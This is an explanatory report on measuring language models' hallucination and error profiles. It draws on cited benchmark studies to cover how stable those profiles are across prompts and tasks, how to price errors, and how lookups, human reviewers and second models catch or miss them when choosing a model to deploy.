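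For ambiguous requests, the model can earn full marks by asking a question or by stating its reading and going ahead, and the institute may prefer one of these replies. If the model's best guess at the meaning is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess wastes *L* minutes, and answering a question takes *a* minutes, then asking saves time on average when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *a*. Suppose a wrong memo wastes 30 minutes and answering a question takes one. If 80% of staff who write "Georgia" mean the country, guessing wastes six minutes on average, so the model should ask. If 98% do, guessing wastes 0.6 minutes on average, so the model should state its reading and go ahead.

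The institute should record each item's result next to its twin's. A model that answers a question about an invented paper as if it existed, but answers correctly about the real one, needs a check that papers exist. If the model refuses both requests, it may be too cautious or lack the information. Repeating the request about the real paper, with its text supplied, will show which.

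## Whether a profile belongs to the model or to the task

Suppose the institute grades its memos and finds that one model misattributes 4% of its claims and another 12%. Those rates might reflect the requests in the test, the way staff worded them, or luck on a single run, rather than the models themselves.

### Four kinds of stability

The institute can check a result by changing one thing at a time and keeping the rest of the configuration fixed.

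| What changes | How to check | If the result doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run each request several times | A single answer is partly luck |
| The wording | Send each request in several equivalent versions | The rate depends on how staff write |
| The questions | Draw new requests of the same kind | The first sample happened to suit one model |
| The task | Test another job, such as contracts instead of memos | Each task needs its own row in the profile |

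In each case the institute should look separately at single answers, error rates and rankings, because one can stay stable while another changes. For example, when Deniz and colleagues generated new questions for SSP-Bench, the ranking of the models changed little, but GPT-5's error rate fell from 16% to 7%.

### Splitting an outcome into parts

Statisticians describe each graded answer as a sum:

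outcome = overall mean + model + item + model-by-item + noise

The outcome is 1 if the answer contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. The overall mean is the error rate across all models and items, where each item is one request. The model term is one model's error rate minus the overall mean, and the item term is one item's error rate across all models minus the overall mean. The model-by-item term, or interaction, is how much better or worse a model does on an item than its general quality and the item's difficulty would predict. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same item.

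The same sum works for whole tasks, with error rates in place of single answers. The invented example below ignores noise.

| | Memos | Contracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 18% | 11% |
| Model B | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Average | 8% | 16% | 12% |

The model term is −1 point for A and +1 for B. The task term is −4 points for memos and +4 for contracts. Without an interaction, A's error rate on contracts would be 12 − 1 + 4 = 15% and B's would be 12 + 1 + 4 = 17%, so A would be ahead by two points. A's actual rate is three points higher, at 18%, and B's is three points lower, at 14%, so B is ahead by four points. On memos, the interaction widens A's lead from two points to eight. An office that bought A for contracts because of its better average would get four more errors per hundred than with B.

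Averaging the square of each term over the four cells shows how much that term matters. The average is 1 for the model term, 16 for the task term and 9 for the interaction, which gives a total variance of 26. So the model explains about 4% of the variance, the task 62% and the interaction 35%.

A full profile is worth measuring only if the interaction between model and task is large. With no interaction, one score per model and one difficulty per task would reproduce the whole table, and a leaderboard would be enough to choose a model.

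An interaction doesn't always reverse a ranking. Suppose a weak model fails both easy and hard requests, while a strong one fails only the hard ones. This is also an interaction, because the models differ on the easy requests and tie on the hard ones, but the weak model never does better. The best evidence for separate profiles is therefore a pair of models whose ranking reverses from one task to another.

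### Evidence that models differ

Differences between models can be too large to be chance. In Dasu and colleagues' study of impossible programming requests, MiniMax-M3 hallucinated on 23% (interval 18–28%) and CodeLlama 7B on 90% (86–93%). Size and age probably explain much of that gap, but Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which both have 32 billion parameters, were also far apart, at 37% (31–43%) and 68% (63–73%). The intervals come from resampling the requests, so a new set of similar requests would be very unlikely to close either gap.

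Models that hallucinated more on the impossible requests also tended to hallucinate more on the matching solvable requests, with a correlation of 0.64. Dasu and colleagues conclude that their test measures a general disposition to fabricate. MiniMax-M3 was an exception, with the lowest rate on impossible requests but a rate of 9% on solvable ones, against an average of 5%. This is probably because eight of its 91 replies to solvable requests reached the output limit, and the study counts such replies as hallucinations.

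Models can also differ in the kinds of error they make. In Naser's citation study, the two GPT-5 models had an unusual share of references that barely resembled any real paper. But the mix of errors may simply change with the error rate. In the programming study, the two oldest models warned the user in only 4% of their hallucinations, while the three models with the lowest hallucination rates did so in 29%. If models that hallucinate less generally give warnings in a larger share of their hallucinations, the mix of errors adds little to the overall rate.

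A clearer example of a model's own habits comes from HalluScore, the test of Arabic questions by Alansari and Luqman. They counted partial errors, in which the main answer is right but the model adds a false detail. They told every model to answer briefly, yet average answers ranged from 5 words for OpenAI's o3 to 25 for Claude Opus 4. The five models that averaged more than 13 words made partial errors in about 3% of their answers, compared with about 1% for the other 12. (The paper labels its figures as percentages, such as 0.03%, but a single answer out of 827 is already 0.12%, so 0.03 must mean 3%.)

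Length doesn't explain all of this. Grok 4 had the highest rate of partial errors, 4%, though its answers averaged only 14 words. Only an answer with a correct main point can contain a partial error, so models that are often wrong have fewer chances to make one. Grok 4 got the main point right about a third of the time, so roughly one in eight of those answers included a false detail, compared with about one in 75 for GPT-5. An editor who checks only the main point of each answer would miss many more errors from Grok 4 than from GPT-5.

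### Evidence that the request matters more

Dasu and colleagues also found that differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. Of the 270 impossible requests, 33 fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, including 11 that fooled all 17, and 10 fooled none.

The other 51% combines interaction and noise. Since each model answered each request only once, the study can't separate the two.

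The share is only 15%, even though the models' hallucination rates range from 23% to 90%, because each outcome is scored yes or no. At an overall rate of 54%, the outcomes have a variance of 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.248. The variance of the 17 models' rates is 0.036, about 15% of that. Most single outcomes would be hard to predict even if each model's rate were known exactly.

The choice of model can matter to a buyer even when it explains only a tiny share of the variance. If one model makes an error in 4% of memos and another in 8%, the choice between them explains less than 1% of the variance, although the second makes errors in twice as many memos. The institute can't ask staff to stop sending difficult requests, but it can switch to the better model.

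Both shares also depend on which models and requests the researchers included. Among the five models with the lowest hallucination rates (23% to 40%), which resemble a buyer's shortlist more than the full 17 do, the model would explain only about 2% of the variance. The request's share is large partly because the test mixes misspelled package names, which rarely caused hallucinations, with invented JavaScript packages, which nearly always did. A test of only invented packages would give the request a smaller share. A buyer therefore can't assume that either the 34% or the 15% would hold for another set of models or requests.

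### The 0.41% figure from Whiteboard

The model's share was even smaller on the benchmark Whiteboard. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, gave 79 models the same 80 tasks and scored each answer for both imagination (new content that the task allows) and hallucination (content that the task doesn't support). One task was a story about Otto, who can identify coins by weight. A model wrote that Otto recognized some coins as the ones used at a particular spice stall, which the supplied facts didn't support. A program scored the answers, without a judge model.

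Tang and colleagues report that items explained 74.5% of the variance in imagination scores and models 0.41%. The paper's reliability figures confirm that these shares are for imagination, but two appendices repeat them without naming the score, so a reader could easily take them for hallucination results.

Those figures are two coefficients that run from 0 to 1. Let *M* be the variance due to models, *I* the variance due to items, *R* the interaction and noise together, and *n* the number of items:

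- *G* = *M* / (*M* + *R*/*n*)
- Φ = *M* / (*M* + (*I* + *R*)/*n*)

*G* measures how reliably the test compares models with one another. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores on this test and on a second test with the same number of similar items. Item difficulty doesn't enter into *G*, because every model answers the same items. Φ (phi) measures how reliable a score is in absolute terms, so it also accounts for the chance of drawing easier or harder items.

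If *M* is 0.41, *I* is 74.5 and *R* is the remaining 25.09, then 80 items give a *G* of 0.567 and a Φ of 0.248, which match the coefficients Tang and colleagues report for imagination. For hallucination they report 0.765 and 0.663, and solving the two formulas for the shares gives the approximate values in the second row.

| Score | Model | Item | Interaction and noise | *G* | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
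| Imagination | 0.41% | 74.5% | 25.1% | 0.567 | 0.248 |
| Hallucination | about 2.4% | about 39% | about 59% | 0.765 | 0.663 |

The model's share is therefore about six times larger for hallucination than for imagination, though still small. Most of the variation in hallucination comes from interaction and noise, and one answer per item is again not enough to separate them.

Adding items can make up for the model's small share of the variance. By the same formulas, Whiteboard would need about 220 items to reach a *G* of 0.9 for hallucination and about 370 to reach a Φ of 0.9. For imagination, the figures are about 550 and nearly 2,200. In the programming study, which had 270 requests and models that differed much more, *G* works out at about 0.99. So a test can rank a varied group of models very reliably even if the model explains only 15% of the variance.

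Some evidence suggests that Whiteboard's hallucination ranking is stable. Tang and colleagues ran 43 of the models at temperatures of 0 and 0.85, and the two hallucination rankings had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.59 for imagination. But a model also loses points for hallucination if it writes a sentence before the required block of data, so part of the ranking reflects how well models follow formatting instructions. The 2.4% is therefore only a rough guide to how much models differ in telling the truth.

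### Stable averages and unstable answers

Other researchers have changed the prompt and kept the model fixed. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 older open models on multiple-choice questions. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they changed only the order of the options and measured the share of questions on which a model's answer changed with the order. They call this share "ambiguity", although the questions need not be ambiguous. The table shows the results for three of the models.

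| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT answers that changed | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 28.5% | 56.4% | 23.2% | 18.4% |

For each of these models, accuracy on Med-HALT had a standard deviation well under one percentage point across the different orders, but two of them changed their answers to more than half of the questions.

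Accuracy can stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model gets 350 of 1,000 questions right (35%), and after a change of order it again gets 350 right, but only 200 are the same questions. It has lost 150 correct answers and gained 150 others. In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random among four options will score about 25% on every large test, even though it repeats its answer only a quarter of the time.

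The two Llama models had nearly the same accuracy on Med-HALT but very different stability. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept its answer on 69% of the questions, so more of its errors persisted. In one case it recommended tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, whatever the order of the options, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. Llama 3 8B, which lacks the extra training to follow instructions, changed its answer with the order. Repeating the question might alert a nurse to the conflict in Llama 3 8B's answers, but it would make Llama 3 8B Instruct's wrong answer look more certain.

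How stable the errors were also depended on the kind of question. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, stayed the same when Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in the prompt. Models may have learned these misconceptions from their training text, while they were probably guessing on many of the medical questions.

These rates don't apply directly to the institute's memos, because the institute won't be shuffling multiple-choice options. The share of changed answers also rises as a tester tries more options or orders, so studies that try different numbers of prompts aren't comparable. A better measure is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer, which doesn't depend on how many prompts the tester tries.

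Ganesh and colleagues also tested the models with a Wikipedia search. The models made fewer errors overall, but some errors that had been persistent became random. The search often found different documents when the wording changed, and the answer changed with them. The institute's assistant also uses a search, of its library, so the institute should test reworded requests on the whole assistant, not only on the model.

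Average accuracy isn't always stable. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered test questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typing errors or rewording them. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
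|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and changed spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters at the start or end | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 lost more than Claude in three of the four rows, but less when the prompt had extra characters. This suggests that sensitivity to wording depends partly on the configuration, so an office whose staff phrase the same request in many ways has reason to measure it. Each drop is for the worst change in its group, so typical drops would be smaller. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning. Brittlebench measures accuracy in general, so it can't show how many of the new errors were confident falsehoods.

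A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, though with eight models in the main comparison, a very small change in scores could swap two closely ranked models. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that wording accounts for up to half of the variance in a single model's results. They ran each prompt only once, so the estimate includes noise. It also leaves out differences between models, so it can't be compared with the 34% from the programming study.

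### Right once or right every time

The strongest current models are more stable, but they still occasionally fail some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

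The top five models answered 96–98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. They were consistently right, across repeated tries and the variations, on an average of 85.8% of the families.

Much of that drop is arithmetic and doesn't mean the model has become worse. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter measure suits some jobs better. A researcher who asks for one memo needs only that memo to be right, but a newsroom that runs the same instructions on four quarterly reports and publishes the results side by side needs all four to be right.

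The stricter measure also separates the models more clearly. The top five were within about two points of one another on single tries, but their consistency ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). At the other end, one model was consistently right on only 18.6% of the families, although it got nearly all of them right at least once.

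These results come from easy tasks, many of which include pictures, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. They show that trying each task only once can hide differences in reliability between leading models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's lead may not carry over to citations or figures in a memo.

### The same shape at different levels

If all models find the same things difficult, their profiles will have the same shape, and the models will differ mainly in how high their error rates are. The programming study partly supports this. The table shows how often models accepted different kinds of invented software.

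| Invented item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python module | 63% | 50% |
| Java feature | 33% | 15% |

The order is the same in both columns. A team that writes JavaScript should therefore expect more invented packages than a team that writes Java, whichever of these models it uses. Citation errors show a similar pattern. Every model in Naser's study did worse on recent papers, and all three in the study by Zhong and colleagues did worse on obscure ones.

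But the rates don't fall evenly as models improve. The smallest models' hallucination rate was four percentage points higher on plausible inventions than on theoretical impossibilities, while the largest models' was 29 points higher. A profile of an old, small model would therefore underestimate a newer model's ability to recognize theoretical impossibilities and overestimate its ability to recognize invented names.

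Some models' profiles also depart from the common shape. The two gpt-oss models hallucinated on 26% and 30% of the theoretical impossibilities, slightly better than the average for the largest models, but on about 80% of the plausible inventions, much worse than that average. Their profiles are almost identical even though the larger model has nearly six times as many parameters, which suggests that the shape came from how OpenAI trained them rather than from their size.

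MiniMax-M3 departs in the other direction, accepting only 31% of the plausible inventions and half of the invented JavaScript and Rust packages. The smallest models accepted every invented package in those two languages, so switching from CodeLlama 7B to MiniMax-M3 would halve the number accepted. Dasu and colleagues' results are therefore more encouraging than their claim that replacing the worst model with the best would keep nearly all of the hallucinations that attackers can exploit by registering invented names.

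HalluScore also shows broad agreement with a few exceptions. Alansari and Luqman give separate error rates for questions that are misleading, depend on Arab culture, concern history or need reasoning. Cultural questions had the highest error rate for 12 of the 17 models. The exceptions were Llama 4 Maverick and all four models built specifically for Arabic. Those four still got most cultural questions wrong, but their training may have changed which questions were hardest for them.

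The exceptions can reverse a ranking, as they did for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B on cultural and misleading questions. Each gap was wider than ten points and was measured on more than 300 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Alansari and Luqman also note that the two Grok models did badly on proverbs and on questions about the source of a quotation. HalluScore has only 20 questions about proverbs and 26 about quotations, so a buyer should retest that result.

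Closely related models often fail on the same questions. For each pair of models, Alansari and Luqman divided the number of questions that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. This overlap was 62% for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about 21% if the two had failed independently. It was 66–70% for the two Qwen models, the two DeepSeek models and the two Grok models, compared with about 40% expected from independent failures.

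GPT-5 had the lowest overlap with most other models, often below 35%, and Alansari and Luqman conclude that it fails on more distinct questions. The measure can't show this, because GPT-5 got far fewer questions wrong, about 208 compared with about 662 for o3. Even if o3 had failed every question that GPT-5 failed, their overlap would be only 208/662, or 31%. The questions GPT-5 failed may be the hardest of those that other models also fail.

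A buyer can therefore use published tests to predict part of a model's profile, even if those tests cover other models. If recent papers and invented packages are hard for every model tested so far, the institute should include them in its own test. Such predictions are less reliable for models with special training, such as those built for one language or profession, and when search or another tool is added. In the HalluHard results, search reversed the ranking of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions.

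### Checking the institute's own results

The institute could estimate how much of its profile will last by running 100 of its test requests twice on every model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the variance due to noise is half the share of outcomes that change between the two runs. If 8% of outcomes change, the noise variance is 0.04. At an error rate of 20%, the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so noise accounts for a quarter of it. Subtracting the shares due to the model and the item as well leaves an estimate of the interaction between them.

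The institute should then send the same 100 requests in a second wording. If 8% of outcomes change between identical runs and 9% change between wordings, the wording hardly matters. If 25% change between wordings instead, it should include several wordings of each request in its test, or give staff a standard form to fill in.

To see whether a difference between models would hold on new requests, the institute can randomly split its requests for one task in half and compare the models on each half. Suppose Model A misreports figures in 5% of memos in one half and 6% in the other, while Model B does so in 12% and 11%. That difference will probably hold on similar requests. If A's error rate is ten points lower than B's in one half but three points higher in the other, the institute should collect more requests before adding the difference to the profile. But both halves come from the same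 task, so even close agreement between them doesn't justify using the memo results to choose a model for contracts.

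## Turning a profile into a deployment decision

If a profile stays accurate on new requests, the institute can use it to predict which errors a model will make, but the profile alone doesn't determine which model to buy. To choose, the institute can assign a cost to each type of error, subtract the errors that its checks will catch, and compare the models by the cost of the rest. It should then rule out any model that breaks a fixed limit, however low that model's average cost. It may choose one model, divide the tasks between two, or deploy none.

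### Pricing the errors

An error's price is its average cost when it reaches a reader. If a wrong figure takes $20 of staff time to correct and has a 2% chance of causing a $9,000 mistake, its price is $20 + 0.02 × $9,000, or $200.

The people who deal with the consequences of an error can usually estimate them best. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 visit notes drafted by an AI and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The institute could rate errors from its own test in the same way, but it would still have to convert the ratings into money, because an error rated 4 may be far more than twice as bad as one rated 2.

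The invented example below compares two shortlisted models over 1,000 answers.

| Type of error | Price | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | $500 | 20 | 60 |
| Number | $200 | 60 | 20 |
| Ambiguity | $20 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total cost** | | **$24,000** | **$36,000** |
| **Total cost with a reference lookup** | | **$14,500** | **$7,500** |

Both models make 180 errors, so they tie on a simple count. When each error is priced, A is $12,000 cheaper because it makes fewer of the expensive citation errors. But if the institute already runs a program that looks up every reference and catches 95% of citation errors, only one of A's 20 and three of B's 60 get through, and B becomes $7,000 cheaper. The ambiguity errors cost $2,000 with either model, so they affect only the decision whether to deploy at all.

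Caught errors also cost money, because someone has to find another source or rewrite the sentence. If each repair takes $30 of staff time, A's 19 repairs add $570 and B's 57 add $1,710. B still costs less, with a total of $9,210 against $15,070 for A.

### What could reverse the choice again

B makes 40 more citation errors than A, which would cost $20,000 if the lookup caught none of them, while A makes 40 more number errors, which would cost $8,000. Ignoring the cost of repairs, A is therefore cheaper whenever the lookup misses more than 40% of citation errors.

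The lookup could easily miss that many, because a real source passes even if it doesn't support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions answered from memory and checked 5,140 of the laws and rulings they cited. About 45% were real but wrong for the claim, and only 1.6% did not exist. A lookup that checked only for existence would have caught about 3% of those bad citations. At that rate A would cost $23,700 and B $35,000, so A would again be the better choice.

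The lookup may also work better on one model's errors than on the other's. If it catches 95% of A's citation errors but only 70% of B's, B's cost rises to $15,000, just above A's $14,500.

The lookup removes errors only if staff correct the citations it flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-aid payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, and also tests 60% and 100%. If the institute's staff corrected only 60% of flagged citations, the lookup would remove 57% of the errors (0.95 × 0.6) and A would be $600 cheaper.

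The prices assigned to errors matter less here, but they can still change the decision. If the lookup catches 95% of citation errors, B remains the better choice unless a citation error that escapes it costs more than $4,000 or a wrong number costs less than $25. An invented case in a court filing could cost a law firm far more than $4,000. The firm should base its estimate on the errors that get past its checks, since these may be worse than average.

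Uncertainty in the error rates is a smaller risk. If each rate came from 200 answers, the interval would be about 35 to 102 for A's 60 number errors per 1,000, and about 8 to 50 for B's 20. B stays cheaper as long as A makes at least six more number errors per 1,000 than B, and the chance that the true gap is smaller is only about 4%.

The institute can test all of these inputs together. A computer draws a plausible value for each rate, price and catch rate, works out which model is cheaper, and repeats this several thousand times. If B is cheaper in 95% of the draws, choosing B is fairly safe. If B is cheaper in only 60%, the institute should measure whichever input changes the result most often. Here that is probably the lookup's catch rate, which the institute can estimate by running known citation errors from each model through the program.

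### Matching checks to errors

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in a catalogue or package registry | Invented references and packages, wrong authors or dates | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Comparison with the source | Misattributed claims, figures from the wrong row or year | Mistakes in the source, and claims with no source |
| Recalculation | Wrong sums and percentages | Correct sums based on wrong figures |
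| Prompt to ask for clarification | Requests that the model recognizes as unclear | Gaps that the model doesn't notice |
| Human review | Any error the reviewer looks for | Plausible details, and things left out |

Reviewing false alarms can take more work than running the check itself. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated lookup on 2.2 million citations in published computer science papers. It flagged 2,530, but reviewers confirmed only 739 as invalid, so about 70% of the flags were false alarms. Sixteen researchers needed about a month to review the flagged citations. The share of false alarms should be lower for a model that often invents references, because more of the flagged references will be invalid. The program compared only titles, so it would pass a reference with a real title and invented authors.

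The right balance between missed errors and false alarms depends on the price of the error. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested models as detectors of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of 20 real hallucinations and raised false alarms on 0.3% of the error-free items. A smaller model trained for the task found all 20 but raised false alarms on 22.1%. In 1,000 answers with 20 errors, the first would raise about three false alarms and the second about 217. If each takes five minutes to dismiss, at $60 an hour, the three extra errors cost about $360 each to find. That is worth paying for a $500 citation error but not for a $200 wrong number. (Twenty hallucinations are too few to establish either detector's catch rate precisely.)

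Using two kinds of check makes the result depend less on how well either one works. In the food-aid simulation, 21 jurisdictions met their error target when the AI flagged every detectable error, and 17 did when it flagged 60% of them. With ordinary human review added, those numbers rose to 27 and 25.

### How many errors people catch

People usually review a model's output for errors that no program can catch, but they often miss them. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to Epocrates, the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that only one doctor sent no faulty replies.

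Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The readers first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then 40 suggestions of which 12 were wrong, so the drop may be different in a real clinic.

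In the *GhostCite* survey, 76.7% of academic reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

Review can work much better than this. According to *For the record*, an overview of AI note-taking in healthcare, when clinicians reviewed notes produced by speech recognition, clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that clinicians can compare the note with a conversation they remember. Omissions are harder to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. In another trial, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed an invented procedure from a draft, and the least experienced physician left it in.

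These catch rates determine whether review is worth paying for. *For the record* reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. At $60 an hour, that would cost the institute $4,500 per 1,000 answers. With the lookup in place, Model B's remaining errors cost $7,500, so review pays only if it removes at least 60% of that cost. Reviewers as good as those clinicians, who removed 88% of the errors, would reduce error costs by $6,600. Reviewers like the doctors in the messaging study, who dealt adequately with perhaps 25–35% of errors, would reduce them by at most about $2,600.

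How the institute organizes the review also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing a model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but not when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. The institute could therefore ask a reviewer to find the infection rate in the paper before seeing the memo's figure. A clearer display may not be enough, because in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

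Any reviewer, human or model, also needs to know the real error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts of business briefs, 30% of which contained errors. When told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review and let no wrong figure through. An outdated profile that makes a model look more reliable than it is could therefore do more harm than no profile.

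### Using a second model as a check

A second model costs much less than a reviewer, and agreement between models is often good evidence that a reference is real. In Naser's audit of ten models, the catalogues contained 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited, 87.4% of those that two cited, and 95.6% of those that three or more cited. Repeating the request to one model worked nearly as well. Of the titles that a model gave in only one of three attempts, 28.6% were in the catalogues, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

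Those figures may be too favourable. If they include requests where models chose from a supplied list, some of the agreement comes from that list rather than from memory. The filter also discards real papers that only one model cites, which are probably the less famous ones. Agreement on a title doesn't show that the paper supports the claim. The institute can look references up directly, so the filter would mainly help with sources that catalogues cover poorly.

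The filter works because there are countless ways to invent a title, so two models rarely invent the same one. It works less well when models share a misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

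A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time and their failures are independent. Both are right on 36% of questions and both are wrong on 16%. If *c* is the chance that two wrong answers match, the share of agreed answers that are right is

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16*c*)

| Source of the wrong answers | *c* | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
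| Each model invents one of 1,000 equally likely titles | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| Each model picks one of three wrong options at random | 33% | 87% |
| Average in the larger question set of Kim and colleagues | 60% | 79% |
| Average in the Colombian law test | 87% | 72% |

Agreement therefore makes an invented title very unlikely, but in the last row it raises the chance of a correct answer only from 60% to 72%. Agreement between real models is weaker evidence than in the table, because they also tend to fail on the same questions. If both models failed on the same 40% of questions, the 72% would fall to 63%.

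The Colombian law test also shows how shared errors affect a vote. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Part of the shortfall came from giving a model with 58% accuracy as much weight as one with 91%. Shared errors explain most of it, because 15 models with the average accuracy of about 75% and independent errors would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is little evidence of the models' knowledge, since 15 models guessing at random among four options would reach 98.7%.

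Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. On one dataset the three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made three votes worth about 1.4 independent ones. A majority vote raised accuracy to 93% on that dataset and lowered it from 71% to 68% on a second. Errors can be even more correlated when models estimate quantities. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 estimates from different small models carried as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

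Agreement among several models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct, but they can still all be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the wrong answer on six of 198 science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Four of the six were genuine shared errors, including one in which all four models followed the same convention and reported the heat of a reaction per mole.

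A second model can also check a draft for mistakes, which doesn't depend on both models giving the same answer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors.

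### Measuring how errors overlap

The institute can use its own test results to estimate how much a second model would help. As in the HalluScore comparison, it can measure the overlap in errors by taking the requests that at least one model got wrong and calculating the percentage that both got wrong. If the models' error rates are *p* and *q* and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

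*FinGREAT* (2026) reports that two current models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each misclassified 35 of 483 financial passages. If their errors were independent, they would have had two or three in common, an overlap of about 4%. Instead, they shared 27 of the 43 passages that at least one of them got wrong, or 63%. Using Astra to check Fable would therefore catch the eight errors that only Fable made, plus any shared errors where the two chose different wrong labels.

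Error overlap has to be measured on the task in question. In *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, Madhyastha (2025) found overlaps of 68–83% among four leading models on instruction-following tasks and 55–63% among four models in mathematics. The two groups were not identical, so the models may account for some of the difference. Madhyastha warns that the measure is unstable when either model makes fewer than about ten errors. The study did not test whether combining models with a low overlap improves results.

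Checks that work in different ways may share fewer mistakes than similar models do. *Theoria* (2026) compared two models that judged whole solutions with a method that checks each step. Of the 15 problems misjudged by at least one of the three, only two were misjudged by all three. For the institute's memos, a second model that reads the cited paper is therefore likely to catch more errors than a second model that answers the same question from memory.

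### Limits, and the final choice

A low average cost can hide an error that the institute could never accept, such as a wrong dose in advice for infants. The institute should set a limit on such errors that savings elsewhere cannot offset. Suppose it allows at most two citation errors per 1,000 answers to reach readers. Model A lets through one and Model B three, so B fails even though it is $7,000 cheaper. If the institute can improve the lookup to catch 97% of citation errors, B lets through 1.8 and passes. The limit should apply to the upper end of the interval, not the estimate, so showing that a model meets a limit this strict takes well over a thousand checked answers.

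Dividing the work between the models can cost less than using either one alone. If A could supply the references and B the figures, at the same error rates as before, the total without a lookup would be $16,000, compared with $24,000 for A alone. With the lookup, the total would be $6,500. That is $1,000 less than B alone, a saving that may not cover the cost of running two systems.

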